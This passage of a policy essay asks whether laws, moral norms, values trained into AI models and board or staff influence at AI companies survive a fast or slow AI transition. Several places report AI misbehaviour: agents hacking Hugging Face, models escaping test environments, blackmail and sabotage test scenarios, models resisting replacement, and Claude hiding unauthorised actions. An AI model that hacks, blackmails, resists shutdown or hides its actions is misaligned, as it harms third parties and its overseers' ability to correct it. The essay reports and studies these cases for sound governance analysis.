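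If a model can complete 27-hour tasks when the law passes, its successors would be able to complete 864-hour tasks, about five months of full-time work, when the measures begin. Rules designed for the first model might suit the later ones badly. On the older trend, in which the length of tasks models can complete (their time horizon) doubled every seven months, the increase over the same period would be only sixfold. If AI took over AI research and time horizons began to double every month, the 32-fold increase from 27 to 864 hours would be complete more than a year before the measures began.

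The delay before a law passes also counts. If Congress took a year to approve the bill, the total wait would be 30 months and the change about 320-fold. Eleven AI bills cleared committee in the summer of 2026, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The wait also continues after a law passes. A year after California passed its own law on advanced AI, the state still had important choices to make about how to implement it. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) examines those choices.

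A law can bring its simplest powers into force first. The SAFE AI Act would let the Commerce Secretary issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately. Such an order can come quickly because it doesn't require a full set of standards or trained inspectors, though the Secretary would still need to know that something was wrong.

Governments could also slow AI down to give themselves more time. In the summer of 2026, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of pacing automated AI development. If such limits stretched the doubling time to a year, 18 months would bring only a 2.8-fold change. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) argues that the United States could begin alone. This would slow China too, because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to copy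 or steal. But the paper's proposals were developed in less than a week and are described there as tentative, and a law to slow AI would take time to pass.

### Who could still enforce the rules of 2026?

Enforcement depends on the enforcer having something the leading actor needs or fears. The table gives rough judgements about the main rules that existed or were under discussion in December 2026, assuming the proposed ones pass.

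| Rule | Enforcer | Enforcer's leverage | Slow, several powers | Fast, one power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **EU AI Act** | European Commission | Fines and access to the European market | Probably lasts | Probably loses its force |
| **US bills** | Commerce Department | Halt orders, backed by courts and police | Probably last, with changes | Last only if the US government wins and still wants them |
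| **UN rules on autonomous weapons** | The countries that sign | Fear of retaliation | Might last between evenly matched rivals | Lose their force |
| **Companies' safety rules** | The companies themselves | Control of their own staff and computers | Competition may wear them down | Last only if that company wins and its leaders still want them |

**The EU AI Act.** Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose AI models, with fines of up to 3% of a company's yearly sales. These powers faced an early test after AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic hacked the AI company Hugging Face and three other firms. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, the Commission was assessing the two companies' replies in early December and could open formal investigations that month.

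The companies may be able to argue that the Act doesn't apply. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that lawyers disagree about how broadly the Act applies, including over its exemption for research. If that exemption covers models a company is still testing, the Act may not apply where a software intelligence explosion would begin.

The Commission's leverage also depends on companies wanting European customers. A firm with $50 billion in yearly sales would risk a fine of $1.5 billion, which it might accept to stay ahead. If it kept its best model for its own research, it would have no European sales of that model to lose. In a slow transition, companies would need customers for many years, so the Commission would have more leverage.

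All three US bills would set up a new regulator in the Commerce Department and allow the government to block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues note that this would in effect write the Trump administration's current practice into law, which should make it harder for a later president to drop. The FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Both the MONITOR and FRONTIER Acts would rely on independent organisations to check the models.

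The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal use as well as before release. Testing before internal use could be crucial in a fast transition, because a company might never release the model that gives it a decisive lead. The government could also limit how quickly a company's AI improves and require a certain amount of human oversight, which could rule out fully automated AI research.

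The US government has far more leverage over American AI companies than anyone else, since it can send police to their offices. But if it took over the leading project, it would be both the enforcer and the actor that most needed restraining. A Commerce Secretary who can halt any company's model could use that power to protect the public or the government's own lead. If the power were used to protect the government's lead, the law would still be in force but would no longer serve its original purpose.

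The 128 member countries of the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement. In November 2026 they failed to open negotiations on a binding treaty about weapons that choose and attack targets without human intervention. A campaign group had counted 98 countries that supported such negotiations or were open to them, but powers including the United States and Russia blocked the talks, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, reports that Russia refused to accept even the word "negotiate".

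Government experts will spend 2027 and 2028 drafting a text on autonomous weapons, and countries will decide afterwards whether to make it binding. Brazil's ambassador said, "Technology is moving faster than diplomacy" (ABC News, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, 2026). At METR's rate, the length of tasks AI can complete would grow about 100-fold over those two years.

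A unanimity rule protects existing treaties, but it has also kept countries from agreeing on one for drones that pick their own targets. Even if such a treaty were binding, only its members could enforce it. Evenly matched rivals might hold each other to it, but they would struggle to verify compliance because a drone that picks its own targets can look just like one with a human pilot. A non-binding agreement could still have some effect. MacAskill and Moorhouse think norms set now could influence how many drones countries build later.

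**Companies' safety rules.** A company can change its own rules much faster than a parliament can change a law, and OpenAI rewrote its safety rules during 2026. A company can quickly fix an inadequate rule, but it can weaken its rules just as quickly under pressure from competitors. Representative Sara Jacobs, a sponsor of the SAFE AI Act, complains that companies write their own rules while their models break out of test environments (quoted in Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

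Outside checks would help if someone acted on them. A White House body called the SI Force has told the leading developers to hire external safety auditors by 31 December 2026. An auditor can find that a company has broken its rules, but usually needs a government, an investor or the public to make the company stop. If that company wins a fast transition, they may all be unable to stop it.

### Rules that last too well

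Vaintrob and West's worry about farm subsidies shows how a rule could survive when it shouldn't. Suppose a law makes the government buy whatever meat farmers can't sell, at a price that covers their costs. People then switch to meat grown without animals, until the government is the farms' only customer. Normally the growing bill would give Congress a reason to repeal the law. But if the purchases cost $100 billion a year and the economy grows tenfold from $30 trillion, the bill's share of output falls from 0.33% to 0.033%, and few voters care enough to fight the farm owners over it.

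Officials sometimes let an outdated law lapse by not applying it. An AI system that automatically placed the meat orders the law required, and took officials to court if they cancelled them, would prevent this. The farms could then keep raising animals for decades to produce meat that nobody ate.

Treaties could have the same problem. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that countries could make an AI-enforced agreement that lasts indefinitely, even if both sides came to regret it. The enforcement that makes a power-sharing deal believable would also make its mistakes hard to correct. Negotiators could allow the agreement to be changed with both sides' consent, but a side that gained enough influence over the other might obtain that consent unfairly.

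A weak law can also do harm by taking the place of a stronger one. In October 2026 *Politico* published a draft AI bill that Anthropic had been circulating among members of Congress. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) says the bill would arguably make it harder than it is today to stop the release of a dangerous model, and that passing it could forestall better regulation. Campaigners therefore need a better reason to accept a law than that laws tend to last.

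An expiry date limits the damage from a bad rule. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a June 2026 draft that would have overridden state AI laws for three years. That is short for a federal law, but it allows ten doublings at METR's rate, or about a 1,000-fold change. A rule could instead expire, or come up for review, when AI models pass a certain test. It would then last longer in a slow transition than in a fast one.

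### What makes a rule more likely to last?

The best evidence suggests that policies tend to last, since narrow referendum wins in US states still affected policy a century later. This is a good reason to expect a law passed now to survive a slow transition. But those states never lost the power to enforce their laws, so the evidence is a poor guide to a fast transition, in which governments might lose that power.

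There is also fairly good historical evidence that a rule is more likely to keep its force if its enforcer has something the strongest actor needs. Being needed in this way protected the cochineal growers of colonial Mexico, while the Crown's grant-holders lost that protection. These cases concern communities and officials, so they support the claim about laws only indirectly. The EU's dealings with OpenAI and Anthropic may soon test it more directly.

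The case for starting early rests mostly on arithmetic. If AI keeps improving at its recent pace, that arithmetic is strong evidence that an 18-month delay could be too long, but it doesn't show that a law would survive if it started on time. The case for covering internal use also rests more on logic than on experience, but it is hard to see how a rule that applies only to released models could restrain a company that doesn't release its best one.

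Jacobs describes the SAFE AI Act as built to adapt as the technology changes, which would help keep it relevant. But regulators who can tighten a rule without a vote can usually loosen it without one too. It might be safer to let them tighten rules on their own but require a vote to relax them, though this would make an overly strict rule harder to fix.

The weakest evidence is for rules that machines enforce. Treaty bots, which are AI systems built to enforce an agreement, might eventually make even a very powerful country keep its commitments. But nobody has shown that two rivals would trust the same AI system, or that the stronger one couldn't tamper with it.

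## Do moral norms and the values trained into AI models carry over?

A moral norm can last through the transition if people who still hold power believe in it, or if companies have trained it into AI systems that act for or advise them. A slow transition gives people time to spread a norm or abandon it, while a fast one mostly preserves what the people in charge already believe. Training can give AI models values that hold up in unfamiliar situations, but it often fails to. Later models will probably share those values only if developers train the values into them again.

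### Norms that people carry

Suppose 30% of people think it is wrong to keep farm animals in cages. Each year 3% of the people who disagree come round, and 2% of those who agree change their minds. The share who hold the norm drifts towards 60%, where as many people join as leave. If the share starts at *s*, then after *T* years it is

60% + (*s* − 60%) × 0.95^*T*

After twenty years, the share of people who hold the norm has grown from 30% to 49%. If a campaign had raised the starting share to 40%, the share would be 9.5 percentage points higher after one year than without the campaign, but only 3.6 points higher after twenty. A slow transition can therefore help a norm spread and still erase most of an early campaign's effect. It can also hurt the norm. If 1% of non-holders adopted it and 4% of holders dropped it each year, the share would fall towards 20%. Campaigns have a more lasting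 effect if they change these yearly rates, for example by getting the norm taught in schools. An early campaign might also matter more than this model implies if people copy their neighbours, because a norm that had become common enough could then keep spreading without further campaigning.

A fast transition is more like drawing a small sample of people and adopting their norms. If five random members of the public decided by majority what AI systems would enforce, a norm that 30% of people hold would have a 16% chance of winning. A campaign that raised support to 40% would double that chance to 32%. But the people deciding would probably be executives, officials and AI researchers, and a campaign aimed at shoppers might not reach any of them.

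If three powers each had an independent 30% chance of keeping a norm, there would be a 66% chance that at least one kept it and a 3% chance that all three did. Having several powers is therefore good for a norm that helps wherever people follow it, such as kindness to farm animals, but bad for a norm that any single power can defeat, such as a ban on a dangerous weapon.

### How a written principle reaches the next model

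AI companies write down how they want their models to behave, as OpenAI does in its Model Spec and Anthropic does in its constitution for Claude models. On the podcast *Scaling Laws*, Rozenshtein, Frazier and Askell (2026) discuss how Anthropic uses this 20,000-word constitution in training. Anthropic uses it in both supervised learning, where the model imitates good answers, and reinforcement learning, where the model is rewarded for good behaviour.

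Claude models also help to write the training material for later ones. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) describes how Anthropic produced one set of conversations. Claude invented a situation in which a user wants help with a hard problem, such as a copyright dispute over AI-generated content, and drafted a reply. It then reread the conversation alongside the relevant part of the constitution and rewrote the reply to fit. A model trained on the rewritten replies misbehaved in about 1% of tests. Without the rewriting step the rate was 19%, hardly better than the 22% for a model with none of this training. Most of the benefit therefore came from revising Claude's drafts to fit a document that people had written.

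A value is likely to last longer if the company teaches it to every model from the same document than if each model has to pick it up from the one before. Suppose a value exists only in the models' habits, each new model has a 90% chance of picking it up, and once lost it never returns. It then has a 35% chance of surviving ten generations. If the company instead teaches each model afresh from the document, the tenth model has the same 90% chance of learning the value as the first, and the value can last as long as the document does. Values passed from model to model tend to fade with the number of generations, not the number of years, so they could disappear quickly in a software intelligence explosion, which could fit many generations into a short time.

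A value written into a company's document may not reach its models or last in them. The company may delete the value from the document, or keep it but fail to train it into the model. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged that its models did not yet fully reflect the Model Spec it published in October 2026, and said it was exploring new training methods. A model may also learn the value only for situations like its training examples, or lose it in later training that rewards other things. And if companies switch to training methods that don't use such documents, a value could disappear without anyone deciding to remove it.

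AI systems are starting to design some of this training themselves. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents look for ways to reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour, such as deception and flattery. The agents' best methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each. The agents' methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. This is evidence that a training method can carry over to a larger model, but it doesn't show that the larger model would inherit a value. The agents were also trying to improve scores on existing safety tests, so their work may not help with values that nobody can yet measure.

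### What OpenAI kept and what it cut

The October revision organised the Model Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that as models take more consequential actions, they need good judgement in situations their instructions don't cover. OpenAI also retired much of its detailed style guidance, as Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports.

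Broad values don't always outlast details. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the two versions and found that OpenAI had also dropped its sections on loving humanity and being curious. Loving humanity is about as broad as a value can be, and Mowshowitz objects that it is not a matter of style. OpenAI might answer that its new value of care means much the same thing.

OpenAI's revision kept the absolute prohibitions and essentially the same chain of command, which determines whose instructions a model follows when instructions conflict. OpenAI needs both to keep control of its models. A single revision is weak evidence, but it fits the pattern from the Spanish conquests, in which arrangements lasted when someone powerful needed them.

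### How far trained values generalise

Kutasov and colleagues tested older Claude models on invented ethical dilemmas. In one, the model works as a company's email agent and learns that an engineer is about to wipe it and is having an affair, so it could blackmail him. The other tests offer chances to sabotage research or to frame someone for a crime. The table shows how often Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved after different kinds of extra training. A token is a word or part of a word.

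| Extra training | Amount | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 22% |
| Examples of an AI resisting similar temptations | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar examples in which the AI also reasons about its values | 30 million tokens | About 3% |
| More examples with reasoning | 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| Conversations in which the AI advises a user who faces a dilemma | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

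The last result is the most surprising, because the model was trained on conversations in which the user faces the dilemma and the AI only gives advice. That model also did best on a broader audit of misbehaviour. Training on cases like the test improved test scores but did not reduce misbehaviour on separate audits. This suggests that a model can apply a value in new situations if it learns the reasons for that value.

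The improvements from teaching models about the constitution also survived a round of reinforcement learning. But this was a fairly easy test, because the round used tasks meant to make models less harmful. Kutasov and colleagues don't claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat if later training rewarded cheating.

The values may belong partly to a character that the model plays. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in a story had a name other than Claude. Even after training on the constitution, models gave different answers about what "Claude" believes and what they themselves believe. If the values do belong partly to the character, a company that used the same model without it for internal research might find some of the values missing.

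A second experiment shows how much the written reasons for a preference affect what a model learns from it. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a small model to prefer the same cheeses, for instance cream cheese over Brie. Before that, they had trained one copy on documents that explained these preferences by a liking for affordable things, and the other on documents that explained them by a liking for American things. The first copy went on to prefer cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, while the second took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. A company that trains its models to be kind to dogs could similarly end up with models that care about suffering, or models that care about whatever their owners are fond of.

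Li and colleagues also compared a bare list of rules with two longer versions, one with reasons added and the other with more detailed rules. Both additions reduced misbehaviour, but reasons did more to stop models from twisting their own safety rules to justify harm. One model did this 20% of the time with the bare rules, 12% with extra rules and 2% with reasons. So if a company keeps its broad values but cuts the detail, its models may misbehave more, though not as much as if it kept the rules and left out the reasons.

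Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside AI models, is less encouraging. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Claude and other AI systems have attacked real people's computer systems and tried to hide actions they were not allowed to take. Anthropic has used the methods from *Teaching Claude Why* to train every model it has released since Claude Opus 4.5, so at least some of the Claude models involved presumably had that training.

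The two accounts are compatible, because teaching reasons can work much better than teaching examples and still not work well enough. The experiments are careful but mostly concern older and smaller models, while Lindsey is judging from experience with current ones, so Lindsey's judgement probably deserves more weight in a forecast about far more capable AI. Checking whether a model has adopted a value is also getting harder, because newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning.

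### Should advocates try to add animals or AI welfare?

Some animal advocates already try to influence what AI models value. *Animal advocates should respond to transformative AI maybe arriving soon* (Harris, 2025) describes three ways to do this: proposing principles for AI constitutions, writing training data that nudges models towards concern for animals, and building tests that measure such concern. Compassion in Machine Learning works on training data, and Sentient Futures works on tests.

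One reason to try is that a few sentences in the right document could affect every model a company trains for as long as the sentences stay there. The experiments also suggest that well-explained principles can influence decisions their writers didn't foresee. For example, an AI might one day have to decide whether to allow fish farms in space. Researchers are already exploring the idea, and no current animal welfare law was written with it in mind.

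But a company has little reason to keep a principle that drives away customers. If a restaurant chain's menu-planning assistant kept arguing against beef, the chain would switch to another company's model. A principle may also have little effect even if it stays in the document. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) treats benefiting humanity as the company's goal, not as one that its models should pursue on their own. A model that isn't allowed to promote human welfare on its own initiative is unlikely to promote animal welfare that way. Claude's constitution emphasizes character more, so concern for animals might have more effect there, and so might any mistake in how that concern is worded.

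The attempt could also do harm. Harris warns that clumsy advocacy might alienate the AI researchers whose help advocates need, or make models so pro-animal that the public turns against the idea, as some people did with "woke" AI. A narrow principle could outlast its purpose, as farm subsidies might. For example, an AI trained to insist on roomier housing for hens could help keep obsolete egg farms open.

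These risks reduce the value of the work about as much as the doubts about inheritance do. Suppose a campaign has a 2% chance of changing how future AI treats animals. If a change is 60% likely to help and 40% likely to do equal harm, the campaign is worth as much as a 0.4% chance of a change that is certain to help. If those odds are 90% and 10%, it is worth four times as much. Advocates may therefore gain more from making a principle safer than from making it more likely to last. A principle that covers any being that can suffer and explains why seems safer than a rule about cages, because it would still make sense if farms disappeared.

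AI welfare has one advantage over animal welfare as a cause, because AI systems will almost certainly exist after the transition and farms may not. Harris thinks these systems could become sentient and far outnumber animals. Harris also thinks AI welfare advocacy could easily backfire, and favours groups that put research first, such as Eleos AI.

Concern for AI welfare could make models harder to control. In their main experiment, Li and colleagues taught models to accept their impermanence, partly with ideas from Buddhist philosophy. Combined with training on example conversations, this cut harmful behaviour by models facing replacement from 68% to 5% in one case and from 54% to 7% in another. Teaching models that their survival matters might have the opposite effect. Asking companies to promise how they will treat AI systems may be safer, though such a promise would last only as long as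 the companies had to keep it.

A fast transition would leave little time to revise these documents, which is a good reason to work on them now. If the transition takes decades, persuading the public probably matters more, because their future authors will come from it.

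## Is influence over the few who decide the most durable investment?

Influence over the people who make the key decisions could matter more than any other investment in a fast transition, but it isn't especially durable. Board seats, jobs and contract terms at AI companies have sometimes lost their force within a few years, or just when someone tried to use them. However, they only have to last until the decision is made, which may be soon.

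### Why influence only has to last until the decision

A pivotal actor is a person or body whose decision settles a major outcome of the transition. If a fast transition leaves only a few, the donor's index fund and testing law may depend on markets and courts that no longer matter. If she took the job at an AI company instead, she might be able to talk to a pivotal actor at the right moment. The job needn't survive the transition, because if she persuades the company to share power and it then wins, the effect of her advice could outlast the company.

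The value of her influence is roughly

*p* × *q* × *c*

where *p* is the chance that the actor turns out to be pivotal, *q* is the chance that, if so, her influence lasts until the decision, and *c* is how much she improves the decision.

Suppose her company has a 25% chance of being pivotal, and each year she has a 20% chance of losing her job or her boss's trust. If the decision comes in three years, she has a 13% chance of still having influence over a pivotal company. A testing law with a 10% chance of failing each year and a 5% chance of surviving a fast transition under one power has about a 4% chance of lasting. But her influence fades faster than the law, so with these invented numbers the law has the better chance if the transition is more than about 14 years away. The comparison leaves out *c*, which could be close to zero for a junior employee.

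The donor could easily overestimate *q*. The prospect of a decisive lead makes a company important, but it will also make governments and investors want a say in what the company does, and she may lose her influence as a result.

Competition reduces *c*, because a company with close rivals has less freedom to act on good advice. In February 2026, Axios reported that Anthropic had weakened its promise to pause work on potentially dangerous models. The company would no longer pause if a competitor had released a model at least as good. A single winner would be much freer to take advice, so influence over it could be worth more.

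### What each kind of influence depends on

| Kind of influence | How it works | What ends it |
|---|---|---|
| Board seats and charters | Directors choose the chief executive, and a charter limits what the company may do. | The seat expires, the owners amend the charter, or staff and investors revolt. |
| Staff positions | Employees shape the work and can refuse to do it. | They leave, the company dismisses them, or AI can replace them. |
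| Advice | A leader trusts someone's judgement. | The leader loses power or prefers another adviser, perhaps an AI. |
| Funding | The recipient needs the money. | The money runs out or a richer funder appears. |
| Public office | An official has legal power over the company. | The official loses office or the state can't enforce its orders. |
| Ownership | Shareholders vote on directors and major decisions. | Other shares carry more votes, or the state takes over. |

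Funding may lose its influence fastest, because successful AI companies grow so quickly. A $30 million grant was large for an AI research group in 2017. By October 2026 Anthropic had raised $141 billion (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*), and $30 million is about 0.02% of that. Personal trust has the advantage that it can follow someone from one organisation to another.

### Open Philanthropy's seat at OpenAI

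In March 2017 Open Philanthropy recommended a $30 million grant to OpenAI, then a nonprofit, spread over three years. The foundation received no shares, but its executive director, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board and shared responsibility for overseeing its work on safety and governance. He planned to visit OpenAI about once a week.

Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI — General Support* (2017) says the foundation expected most of the benefit to come from the partnership, not from what the money would pay for. The foundation found it very hard to plan more than ten years ahead. But it thought that if transformative AI arrived within 20 years, OpenAI was fairly likely to be extraordinarily important, and a close relationship would help the foundation respond to whatever happened.

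The foundation judged *p* well. It named OpenAI and DeepMind as the two organisations that best fitted its criteria, and both were still among the leaders in 2026. It could not have chosen Anthropic, which didn't exist yet.

The seat itself lasted about four years. Karnofsky left the board in 2021, and Helen Toner, who had worked at Open Philanthropy, joined it the same year. Estimating *c* is much harder, because nobody knows what OpenAI would have done without them.

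On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board fired its chief executive, Sam Altman, and announced that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Toner was one of the four directors who made the decision. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and investors also pressed for Altman's return. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) recounts that he was back four days after his firing, while most of the directors who had removed him were leaving the board.

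The directors had the legal right to choose the chief executive, but the staff could take most of the company's value elsewhere. This is strong evidence that a formal vote can fail when the people who make the company valuable oppose it, but weaker evidence that such votes always fail. The board explained very little in public, and directors who had prepared their case and won some staff over might have prevailed.

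In October 2025 OpenAI restructured its business as a public benefit corporation, a company that must weigh a public purpose alongside profit. The original nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, owns part of the corporation and appoints its directors. OpenAI also made commitments to the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who can enforce them from outside the company. The 2023 board had no outside enforcer. The commitments may not be permanent, however. A sceptic quoted by Fortune (2026) would not be surprised if OpenAI asked to change the agreement because it was making a stock market listing difficult.

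### Who can overrule Anthropic's founders?

Anthropic tried to give people with no financial interest in the company a lasting say over it. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust holds a special class of shares that can elect directors. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) describes the original plan, in which the trustees would choose one of five directors at first and eventually three. The trustees choose their own successors, in consultation with Anthropic, so new investors can't simply buy seats on the trust.

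Control of most board seats doesn't guarantee a majority of votes, because some of those seats may be empty. In October 2026, shortly before Anthropic sold shares to the public, the Trust controlled four of seven seats, but one of the four was empty. The directors chosen by the trustees therefore had three of the six votes, and the chief executive could break a tie, according to loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*. A company moving very fast could make an important decision before such a seat was filled.

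When Anthropic went public in November, it gave its seven founders a single share that carries 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters. The Trust still elects most of the directors, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Dario Amodei, the chief executive, owned only about 2% of the company before the listing, as The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO* reports, so his influence comes much more from the voting rules than from his wealth. The donor could put her whole million dollars into Anthropic shares and have almost no say. Even if all the other shares were voted with hers, they would carry only 49.9% of the general vote.

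The trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy (Popular AI, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*, 2026). They can replace directors, who can then replace executives, but this takes time. Mowshowitz reads the new rules as letting the founders overrule the Trust if the employees agree. He expects the Trust to run the company once enough founders have left.

If Mowshowitz is right, the Trust is a better investment for a slow transition than for a fast one. Over twenty years, several founders would probably retire and the trustees would gain power. If the decisive choice came next year, the founders would probably make it, and having their confidence would matter more than being a trustee. Outsiders can't easily check how secure the Trust is, because the agreement that governs it isn't public. Before the listing, a large enough majority of Anthropic's investors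 could have ended the Trust, according to Fortune.

### What are a company's terms worth against a state?

Anthropic's contracts barred the US military from using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026, Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, ordered the Pentagon to write "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Amodei three days to accept similar wording, and Anthropic refused.

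On 3 March Hegseth formally declared that using Claude in the Pentagon's systems was a supply-chain risk. Three days later the Pentagon ordered its removal within 180 days. In September a federal appeals court upheld the exclusion by two votes to one. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) summarises the reasoning. The law covers the risk that someone might manipulate a product so it stops working, and the majority held that this includes manipulation by a company with good intentions. Anthropic argued that it had no remote "kill switch", but the judges replied that it shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version, and that the Pentagon couldn't keep using old versions forever.

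Trying to influence the future through how a company trains its models carries a risk, because a principle that makes a model refuse certain orders can give a government a reason to stop using it. Within hours of the Pentagon's move against Anthropic, OpenAI announced a deal to supply models for classified networks, according to Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026). OpenAI said it shared many of Anthropic's concerns, but critics thought its agreement gave the military a lot of freedom. Anthropic's terms kept Claude out of work the company objected to, but probably did much less to stop the Pentagon from doing that work with another company's AI.

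Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented, warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would face the same choice between accepting the Secretary's demands and risking the same label. If she was right, the dispute left every supplier with worse terms. But Anthropic's loss isn't final. In August a court in California set aside a separate designation under a narrower law, and in October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear its case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court probably will, because it has reversed three major pro-government rulings since 2018.

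So far the government has used only some of its power. It stopped buying from Anthropic but didn't take over the company or make it change its terms for everyone else. It has also used informal pressure. Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* reports that the White House asked Anthropic not to give more customers access to its Mythos model. A company with a decisive lead would be harder to replace than Anthropic was in February, which would strengthen its bargaining position but also give the state a much stronger reason to seize it. Someone who expects a seizure should probably lower *p* for companies and consider public office instead.

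### Can staff still refuse once AI does their work?

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reports that many employees no longer believe the two companies can safely release their strongest internal models. It draws on accounts given in November 2026 by more than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates. Some employees think the problem is fixable, while others want the companies to stop training new models. Employees also debate whether to keep future models for internal use only, and some fear that executives will choose profit over safety.

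These employees have influence because the companies need them. The 2023 revolt showed how much they can achieve together, although they used their power to restore a chief executive the board had tried to remove. OpenAI has since told Mills that its new safety requirements could slow releases, and Anthropic has mentioned delaying the training of a recent model to improve security. It isn't clear how much the requirements or the delay resulted from staff pressure.

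Concern among staff doesn't always change what a company does. In September, a Fortune (2026) report on a researcher's resignation from Anthropic quoted someone who said that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are", and who thought companies kept building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors. Google signed a deal with the Pentagon that enraged some of its employees. A company can also remove a source of internal pressure by reorganising, as OpenAI may have done when it disbanded its mission alignment team (Axios, *AI insiders are sounding the alarm*, 2026).

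AI might strengthen the staff's position before destroying it. If AI makes every employee five times as productive, the company loses five times as much output as before when half of them walk out. Even if AI did 99% of the work, ten people could halt a project if nobody else knew how to check it. But once AI could do those last jobs, the company could let everyone go and carry on.

Anthropic already relies heavily on models it hasn't released. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that its staff used two powerful models, one of which it had no plans to release, for coding, longer tasks and generating data. If such models can eventually do all the research, keeping them inside the company would not preserve employees' leverage and might even get them replaced sooner. An Anthropic spokesperson made a related point about danger, telling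 Mills, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe."

Staff could use their present leverage to win rights that last longer. Anthropic's employees now hold shares that let them vote on certain limited matters without having to threaten a strike. But this power still depends on the company having employees, and a company that had automated nearly everything would presumably have few left. Employees can also warn the public, but this helps only if a government or someone else outside the company can act on the warning.

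### Capture, acceleration and legitimacy

Nobody knows which companies or governments will be pivotal, so an investor might spread her efforts across several. This is difficult because trust takes time to build, and she can't sit on the boards of two rivals. Leaders listen most to people they know well, so if she divided her time equally among five actors, she might have far less than a fifth of the influence she could have had over the one that turned out to matter. Skills and a reputation for honesty may be a better hedge, since several actors might value them.

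Someone who gains access may also come to share the views of the people she meant to influence. Hoffman (2017), in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, argued that Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI its endorsement as well as its money in exchange for a board seat. By Hoffman's count, the grant was larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined. A funder that has publicly backed an organisation on that scale may find it embarrassing to conclude that the organisation is doing harm.

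Open Philanthropy disclosed that two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, advised the foundation and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. These ties may have helped the partnership work, but they also gave OpenAI's researchers a chance to influence the foundation. Open Philanthropy expected some of this, and one of its questions for later reviews was whether the partnership had changed its own thinking. It can be hard to tell whether you changed your own mind because you learned something or because you liked your colleagues. An investor could guard against this by writing down in advance what would make her leave and asking an outsider to judge whether it had happened.

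The Amodeis later founded Anthropic with several colleagues from OpenAI. A relationship with them would have given someone access to a second leading company after the formal seat at OpenAI had lost its value.

Access can also speed up the AI development it was meant to restrain. A cautious researcher who joins an AI company probably spends most of her week on the work it hired her to do, and she may help it recruit other cautious people. Anthropic built its reputation on safety, but according to Mowshowitz its core business plan is now to have AI improve AI, because it expects to lose to its rivals otherwise. An investor should count this acceleration against *c*, because the world may be worse off if the researcher's presence brings a dangerous decision forward by a month and improves it only slightly.

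Influence can be wrong even when it works. A director or donor may be trying to shape decisions that could affect billions of people who have never heard of her. She may feel sure that her values are good, but people with much worse values may feel just as sure of theirs, and they can seek private influence too. A self-selecting board of trustees might make wise decisions, but citizens can't vote it out.

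Refusing to seek influence wouldn't make the decisions more democratic, because someone else would still make them. It seems more defensible to seek influence openly and use it to give other people a say, for example by pressing a company to accept outside audits or to give up emergency powers on a fixed date. Openness may also make the influence last longer. OpenAI's directors had legal authority in 2023 but couldn't convince their own staff that they were using it well.

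### Would a single ruler take advice?

If a fast transition ended with one person in charge, an adviser might hope to keep improving that person's decisions for decades. A ruler with no rivals would have little practical reason to be cruel. He could also ask a superintelligent AI to find the errors in his beliefs and would have plenty of time to think about the answer.

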